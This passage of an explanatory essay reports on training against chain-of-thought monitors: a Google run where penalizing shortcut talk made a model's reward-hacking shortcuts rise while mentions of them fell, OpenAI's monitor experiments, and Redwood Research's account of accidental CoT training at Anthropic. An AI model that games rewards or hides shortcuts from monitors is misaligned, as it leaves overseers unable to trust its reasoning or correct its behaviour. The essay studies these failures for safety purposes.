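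If the suspicious features are a fair guide to the total, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts left unmentioned in the model's output rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the model's wording would have seen a large improvement while the underlying behaviour was getting worse.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training signal no longer had access to the written reasoning, and the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk, but not that it caused the 26% rise in suspicious solutions, because reinforcement learning can increase shortcuts whenever they earn a reward. The figures also don't show that the model meant to hide anything. Training could have made certain words less likely without removing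 whatever led to the shortcuts.

Preference tuning can fail in the same way when judges notice only some errors, as when wrong programs passed the judges' own simple tests. Google's run provides a measured example, although it involved a monitor reading the model's reasoning rather than a person judging its answers.

A penalty of this kind can sometimes work. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to detect shortcuts in the written reasoning of a stronger model. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents as long as optimization was light. In the classic over-optimization experiments, the gold score also rose before it fell. A developer who stops early may therefore benefit, but can't tell from the monitored reasoning alone when the benefit has ended.

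Google now cites its accidental run as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Adopting such a policy doesn't ensure that a developer follows it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood, an AI safety research organization, acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when assessing their risks. Redwood is more concerned that such training hides bad behaviour or makes deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Later models may inherit the problem if developers start training them on reasoning that an affected model wrote.
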